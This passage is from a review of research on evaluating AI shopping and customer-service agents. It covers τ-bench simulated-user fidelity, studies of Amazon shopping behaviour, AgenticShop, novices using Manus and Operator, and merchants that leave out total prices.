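Of successful conversations, 24.4% contained at least one broken instruction. When the customer revealed too much, successful agents made about one fewer function call and asked 0.26 fewer questions on average. The agent earned the same reward even though the task no longer required it to ask. A τ-bench success rate is therefore weak evidence that an agent asks for clarification, unless someone has also checked what the customer volunteered.

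Jain and Sandhu acknowledge that high fidelity is not the same as realism. Many real customers open a chat with their name and order number, but a simulated user that did this would lose points. The grading is also imperfect. In telecom, the researchers could check separately whether the simulated customer had carried out the required steps on the phone. It had missed a step in 54 conversations, and in 23 of those the grader still marked every requirement as met.

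### The estimate of under 4%

Yao and colleagues checked their simulated user in 2024 and found little wrong. They tried four ways of prompting the model that played the customer, including one in which it wrote out its reasoning and two in which another model call checked its replies. For each method, they read 50 failed airline conversations. The simulated customer was at fault in one or two of each 50, which they reported as under 4%.

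Leaks could still be frequent, because the researchers read only failed conversations. If a customer volunteers the order number and the agent then succeeds, the conversation is not in the sample. Barres and colleagues, who reported the higher error rates for τ² mentioned earlier, had annotators read successful conversations as well, 100 in airline and 50 in retail.

A larger conflict is with the 40% reported by Seshadri and colleagues, who also examined failures. They studied retail tasks rather than airline tasks, and the two teams may also have assigned blame differently. Yao and colleagues describe a simulated customer who approved the wrong lamp without checking its features. They blame the agent, but someone else could reasonably blame the customer.

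The figure of under 4% is best read as the share of failures in which the benchmark's designers judged that the agent had no reasonable way to succeed. It gives little information about how closely the simulated customer kept to its role.

### Attempts to repair the simulation with prompts

Zhou and colleagues tried to make simulated customers less polite and less forthcoming by changing the prompt. For 25 airline and 25 retail tasks, they instructed GPT-5-mini, acting as the customer, to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask clarifying questions, push back, and show frustration after errors.

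| Measure | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32.0% | 43.0% | 38.0% |
| Uncertain messages | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Emotional messages | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

Politeness and early disclosure moved towards the human values, but uncertainty went past them, and emotion fell despite the instruction to show frustration. Although the simulated user sounded more like a person in some ways, its success rates predicted the human ones less well than before. The researchers tested only one prompt on 50 tasks, so they don't rule out that prompting could work.

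Seshadri and colleagues got similarly mixed results from narrower changes. When they limited GPT-4o to one or two polite expressions per conversation, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level of difficulty. Calibration error fell for speakers of African American English and for Indian and Kenyan participants, but rose for Nigerian participants and speakers of Standard American English.

They also gave the simulated customer a name and a city from one of the three other countries. This improved the fit for India by 7.9 points and worsened it for Kenya by 8.6.

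### The case for keeping simulated users

Despite their findings, Zhou and colleagues defend simulated users for fast, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons between agents. Low cost is a strong argument for using simulated users. In 2025, Barres and colleagues could run every τ² task once for about $40, including the cost of the agent. Recruiting people for as many conversations each time a developer changes a prompt would be impractical.

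Zhou and colleagues suggest testing agents widely with simulated users, then having people attempt a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and includes easy and hard ones. The report should state whether the ranking of agents and the main conclusions stay the same.

Neither τ-bench study shows whether agents would rank in the same order with people as with simulated users, because each tested only one agent with people. Simulation would change the order only if it raised some agents' scores more than others. An agent that rarely asks questions, for example, may gain more from a talkative simulated customer than one that asks carefully, and could then overtake it. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and found much the same order among five simulated users. That supports their index, but it doesn't test whether the two agents would rank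 the same way with people.

The human participants also played assigned roles. Each had an instruction that listed the customer's wishes, often with a second choice in case the first was unavailable. Seshadri and colleagues told their participants not to make up anything beyond the instructions. The participants had none of their own money or travel plans at stake, which may have made them less careful about checking the result and less annoyed when it was wrong.

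Replacing the simulated user with people therefore tests how an agent handles human wording and mistakes, but it doesn't make the request more ambiguous.

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, allowed more room for personal taste. They asked 40 people to complete two shopping tasks with Amazon's Rufus, then built a simulated "digital twin" of each person from their background and had it repeat the tasks. The twins took a similar number of turns and usually matched the person's decision on whether to buy, with an F1 of 0.9. That score may overstate the agreement, since a twin that always bought something would also score well if most people did.

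Customers and their twins chose the same product in only about 2% of pairs. A person who shopped twice might not make the same choice either, so some of these mismatches are not the twin's error. But the twins matched their customers too rarely to serve as simulated shoppers in a benchmark that accepts only one product as correct.

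## Evidence from real shoppers and users of shopping agents

The people who played customers in τ-bench were given written instructions about what to want. Someone shopping for themselves may start with only a rough idea, change it along the way and leave without buying anything. Researchers have recorded how people shop, mostly on Amazon, and have watched novices hand tasks to commercial agents.

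### Searches, reviews and abandoned sessions

*Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used records of 31,865 Amazon sessions from 3,526 customers who had joined a beta test and agreed to share their data. Each session starts with a search and ends when the customer buys something or closes the window. Sessions average about seven actions.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) recorded fewer people for *OPeRA* but learned more about each one. They recruited frequent Amazon customers who planned to buy something in the next few weeks, and had them install a browser extension and shop as usual for four weeks. The extension occasionally prompted shoppers to explain an action. The 51 participants contributed 692 sessions and 604 explanations.

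The shoppers often reworded their searches. In the records used by Lu and colleagues, customers searched 2.82 times per session on average, more than seven times as often as they applied a filter. One customer searched for "disney gift" and then "disney gift card", and another corrected "tee conector" to "tee connector". In a cleaned version of the OPeRA data, filters accounted for 1.8% of clicks and reviews for 20.8%. These shoppers seem to have cared what other buyers thought, but they usually checked reviews one product at a time instead of setting a minimum rating.

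DeepShop's long requests, with their star ratings and sorting rules, therefore don't match how these people shopped. They might still match what people would ask of an agent, since the agent would do the tedious filtering. Another 13.9% of the OPeRA clicks were on product options, so these shoppers were making choices on the page that WebShop's requests specify in advance.

How often people leave without buying depends on how researchers define a session. In the larger set of records, 86% of sessions ended without a purchase, compared with about 39% in the cleaned OPeRA data. Wang and colleagues probably lowered the OPeRA figure by recruiting people who planned to buy, splitting sessions at clicks such as "add to cart", and dropping sessions with fewer than five actions. Shoppers who closed the window also may not have given up, since they may have bought the product the next day or in another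 shop.

The records also don't show whether shoppers formed preferences while browsing. The customer who added "card" to "disney gift" may have wanted a gift card all along, or may have thought of one after seeing the first results, and the clicks would be the same either way. OPeRA's explanations could help, but only about 2% of recorded actions have one. Lu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a reason for each action. These generated reasons helped them train models but aren't evidence of what the customers were thinking.

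### Predicting a shopper's next action

An agent that understood its customer well might need to ask fewer questions. One way to test this understanding is to give a language model the first part of a real shopping session and have it predict what the shopper did next. A prediction counts as correct only if it exactly matches the shopper's action, including the text of any search.

Lu and colleagues ran this test on both sets of records. They also trained small models on recorded sessions, including the reasons Claude had written.

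| Model | Larger Amazon records | OPeRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | – | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 11.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 9.3% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 4.3% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 17.3% | 35.1% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025. Later projects, including Shop-R1 and Customer-R1, use reinforcement learning to imitate shoppers, according to *Architecture-Sensitive Supervised Fine-Tuning for Screen-Conditioned Action Prediction* (2026).

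The low scores don't show that a model would choose the wrong product, because two shoppers can click on different things and still buy the same boots. The models also worked from simplified page code, while the shoppers could see photographs, which matter a lot when choosing a jacket.

The models' errors in predicting when shoppers would leave without buying are more informative. Of the 902 actions that Wang and colleagues used for their own test, 40 were shoppers ending a session without buying. GPT-4.1 predicted 29 such endings, but only five were in the right place. DeepSeek-R1 got one right, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 never predicted that a shopper would leave.

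Lu and colleagues suspect that benchmarks such as WebShop and WebArena encourage this bias by rewarding completed tasks. They didn't test that explanation, and general training to be helpful could have the same effect. Either way, WebShop can't correct the bias, because an agent gets no reward for concluding that none of the products is worth buying.

Wang and colleagues gave the models a profile of each shopper's background, shopping habits and personality, but this didn't improve the predictions much. GPT-4.1 predicted 21.5% of actions correctly with the profile and 22.1% without it, although the profile helped it predict the type of action. Such a profile is therefore a poor substitute for asking what someone wants today. A list of past orders might be more useful.

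### Choosing products for a personal profile

*AgenticShop* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2026) uses profiles of Amazon customers with at least 100 reviews. GPT-5-mini wrote a description of each customer's preferences, based on their purchases and reviews of the type of product they bought most often, such as headphones. The agent receives this description, usually with a request, and searches the open web for suitable products.

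The benchmark's 350 tasks are based on three kinds of shopping identified in earlier user studies. In target finding, the customer wants a particular product, such as a brand of capsule coffee. In alternative selection, the customer names only a type of product and wants to compare options. In open exploration, the customer makes no request, and the agent suggests products they might like.

To judge how well a product fits the customer, GPT-5-mini writes a checklist of about 20 requirements covering brand, price, reviews, function, appearance, and delivery or seller. A program collects information from each recommended product's page, and GPT-5-mini marks each requirement as met or not. The score is the share of requirements met across all recommended products. If an agent recommends three products that meet 8, 6 and 4 of 20 requirements, it scores 18/60, or 30%.

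Kim and colleagues tested eight systems, including ChatGPT and Claude with web search and agents that operate a browser.

| Request | Products | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact product name | Groceries | 19.8% | 37.9% |
| Brand and product type | Groceries | 14.9% | 35.0% |
| Product type only | Electronics | 16.2% | 30.1% |
| Product type only | Home and kitchen | 19.7% | 29.5% |
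| Product type only | Clothing, shoes and jewellery | 14.4% | 27.6% |
| No request | All | 13.6% | 21.2% |

In the table, choices get worse as requests get vaguer, but the products also change, so vagueness may not be the only cause. Among groceries alone, replacing the exact name with a brand and product type lowered the best score by only three points. The agent had the same description of the customer in both cases, which may have made up for some of the missing detail.

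Finding the right product didn't guarantee a high score. When the request gave the exact product name, Claude found a product of the right brand and type 86% of the time but met only 37.9% of the requirements. This is odd because the named product came from the customer's purchase history.

Broken links explain part of the gap. Across all tasks, 30% of Claude's recommendations led to an invalid or irrelevant page. When Kim and colleagues counted only attempts in which every link worked, its score rose to 44.5%. The customer may also have been disappointed with the original purchase, or the checklist may set a higher standard than the customer would. Scoring each customer's favourite purchases would help to separate these explanations by showing how a good purchase scores. Without that baseline, 38% is more useful for comparing agents than for estimating how often they choose badly.

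The checklists do contain information about customers' preferences. Kim and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a customer's checklist and two products, one that the customer had rated highly and one they had rated poorly. It identified the preferred product 81% of the time, compared with 54% when it had only the request. If the checklist drew on the customer's reviews of those same two products, the test was easier than choosing a new product for them. GPT-5-mini also agreed with human judges almost as often as the judges agreed with each other, but the model and the judges were all applying the checklist, and the customers never saw the recommendations.

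Agents in AgenticShop can't ask the customer anything. The customer description summarises past behaviour, but someone who has always bought cheap headphones may want a better pair this time. People who write 100 reviews may also be more particular than most shoppers.

### Handing a trip to an agent

Commercial agents can ask questions, but novices in one study found that the agents often didn't. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people use Manus and OpenAI's Operator, both general-purpose agents. Most used chatbots often, but none had used an agent like these. Each participant did two of three tasks while thinking aloud. One task was to plan a three-day holiday at a destination of their choice, including flights and a place to stay.

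One participant trusted the agent less because it never asked whether they wanted one bed or two, or a view of the pool or the plaza. They probably knew their answers, so the agent only needed to ask. Another participant said, "it doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it".

Many participants wanted to choose the flights themselves. Their choice depended on air miles, the number of stops and the time of day, and they found it hard to explain how these affected one another. Someone might accept a stop if it meant leaving after breakfast, but only on an airline where they collect miles. UserBench's preferences are fixed, so they are much easier to reveal one at a time. When preferences depend on one another, showing the customer a few flights may work better than asking questions.

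Some participants also broke a task into steps and typed only the first one. The agent treated that step as the whole request and started work. WebShop and Mind2Web give the agent a complete task at the start, so they can't test whether the agent would notice that more was coming.

Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into an operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a bot. Operator often froze without an error message, and some people blamed themselves or their computer. A customer who doesn't know the agent has stopped can't take over or give it the missing detail.

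Even so, participants liked the agents. On a standard usability questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, they gave Operator an average of 88.8 and Manus 78.0 for the holiday task. Shome and colleagues suggest that novelty may have raised the scores. They also picked simple tasks that they knew the agents could do. The study is more useful for identifying kinds of problems than for estimating how common they are, and it had no comparison group planning a holiday without an agent. Both products have changed since then, and OpenAI has built Operator into ChatGPT's agent.

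The shoppers Sun and colleagues studied had a similar problem with Amazon's Rufus. Rufus got one person's gender wrong and started by suggesting men's clothes. Others liked how quickly it found products but missed being able to see many options at once.

### When the shop leaves out the total price

An agent can ask every sensible question and still not know whether an offer meets the customer's requirements, because the shop hasn't published the answer. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, October 2026) reports a pilot study of this problem by researchers at Evolutionairy AI, a company in Toronto.

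In the opening example, an agent has to book three nights at a resort within a fixed budget. It finds a nightly rate that includes a mandatory charge, but nothing about tax, so it can't calculate the total even after reading everything available. The customer can't supply the missing figure either, but could decide whether to risk going over budget.

The study calls the customer's instruction, with its budget and conditions, a mandate. Researchers rate each requirement in one of three ways:

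- determinate, if the shop's published information settles whether the offer meets it
- indeterminate, if the information is available but doesn't settle the question
- unknown, if nobody has been able to check

AgenticShop's judge can mark a requirement only as met or not met. It could therefore give the same mark to a hotel that costs too much and one that doesn't publish its taxes, even though the user would need to replace the first but could phone the second to ask about the taxes.

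De Valois-Franklin and colleagues assessed four large merchants in full and couldn't confirm that any met the mandate. Each left either the total price or a refund term unclear. At one, the published terms were enough to reject the offer. An agent can reject an offer over one unsuitable term, but it must check every requirement before it can safely accept.

In a broader automated check of 330 online shops, the researchers' browser assistant could work out the full price at only 18. It didn't put anything in a basket or start a payment, and many shops add tax and delivery at checkout. The check shows that an agent could rarely compare full prices from published pages alone. An agent that went further might have found the total before paying, so the figure is not an estimate of how many purchases would go over budget.

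Some agents can't read merchants' pages at all. In a study of 555 merchant sites, two automated visitors that openly identified themselves both failed to read the home pages of 105 sites. Both failed on 43% of the 35 travel sites. An agent working in the customer's own browser may have better access, and the study treats that as a separate case.

WebArena's impossible tasks come closest to testing this situation, but an agent can pass them by answering "N/A". The customer booking the resort needs to know that the room may fit their budget, that the tax is missing, and whether they can cancel if the total is too high.

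### Satisfaction after the purchase

A purchase doesn't prove that the customer was happy with it. OPeRA doesn't even show whether a payment went through. Its extension skipped checkout pages to protect privacy, so Wang and colleagues inferred a purchase when someone clicked a button such as "buy now".

Participants who used Rufus rated their satisfaction with the chosen product at 4.5 out of 5 on average. Sun and colleagues assigned the tasks, which included finding a $400 monitor and an outfit for a green-themed wedding, and participants only had to put a product in the basket. They gave their ratings immediately afterwards, without having used the products.

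The reviews behind AgenticShop describe products people had bought, but those customers hadn't used the tested agents to choose them. The merchant study's pilot doesn't show whether unclear prices lead to disputes or losses, though there are plans to add outcomes from payment processors to its records.

None of these studies reports how often customers returned, complained about or regretted something an agent had bought for them. A shop could compare return rates for purchases made by agents and by people, but the products would need to be similar. People may trust an agent to reorder printer ink long before they trust it to choose their shoes, so a low overall return rate could just mean that they gave it the easier purchases.
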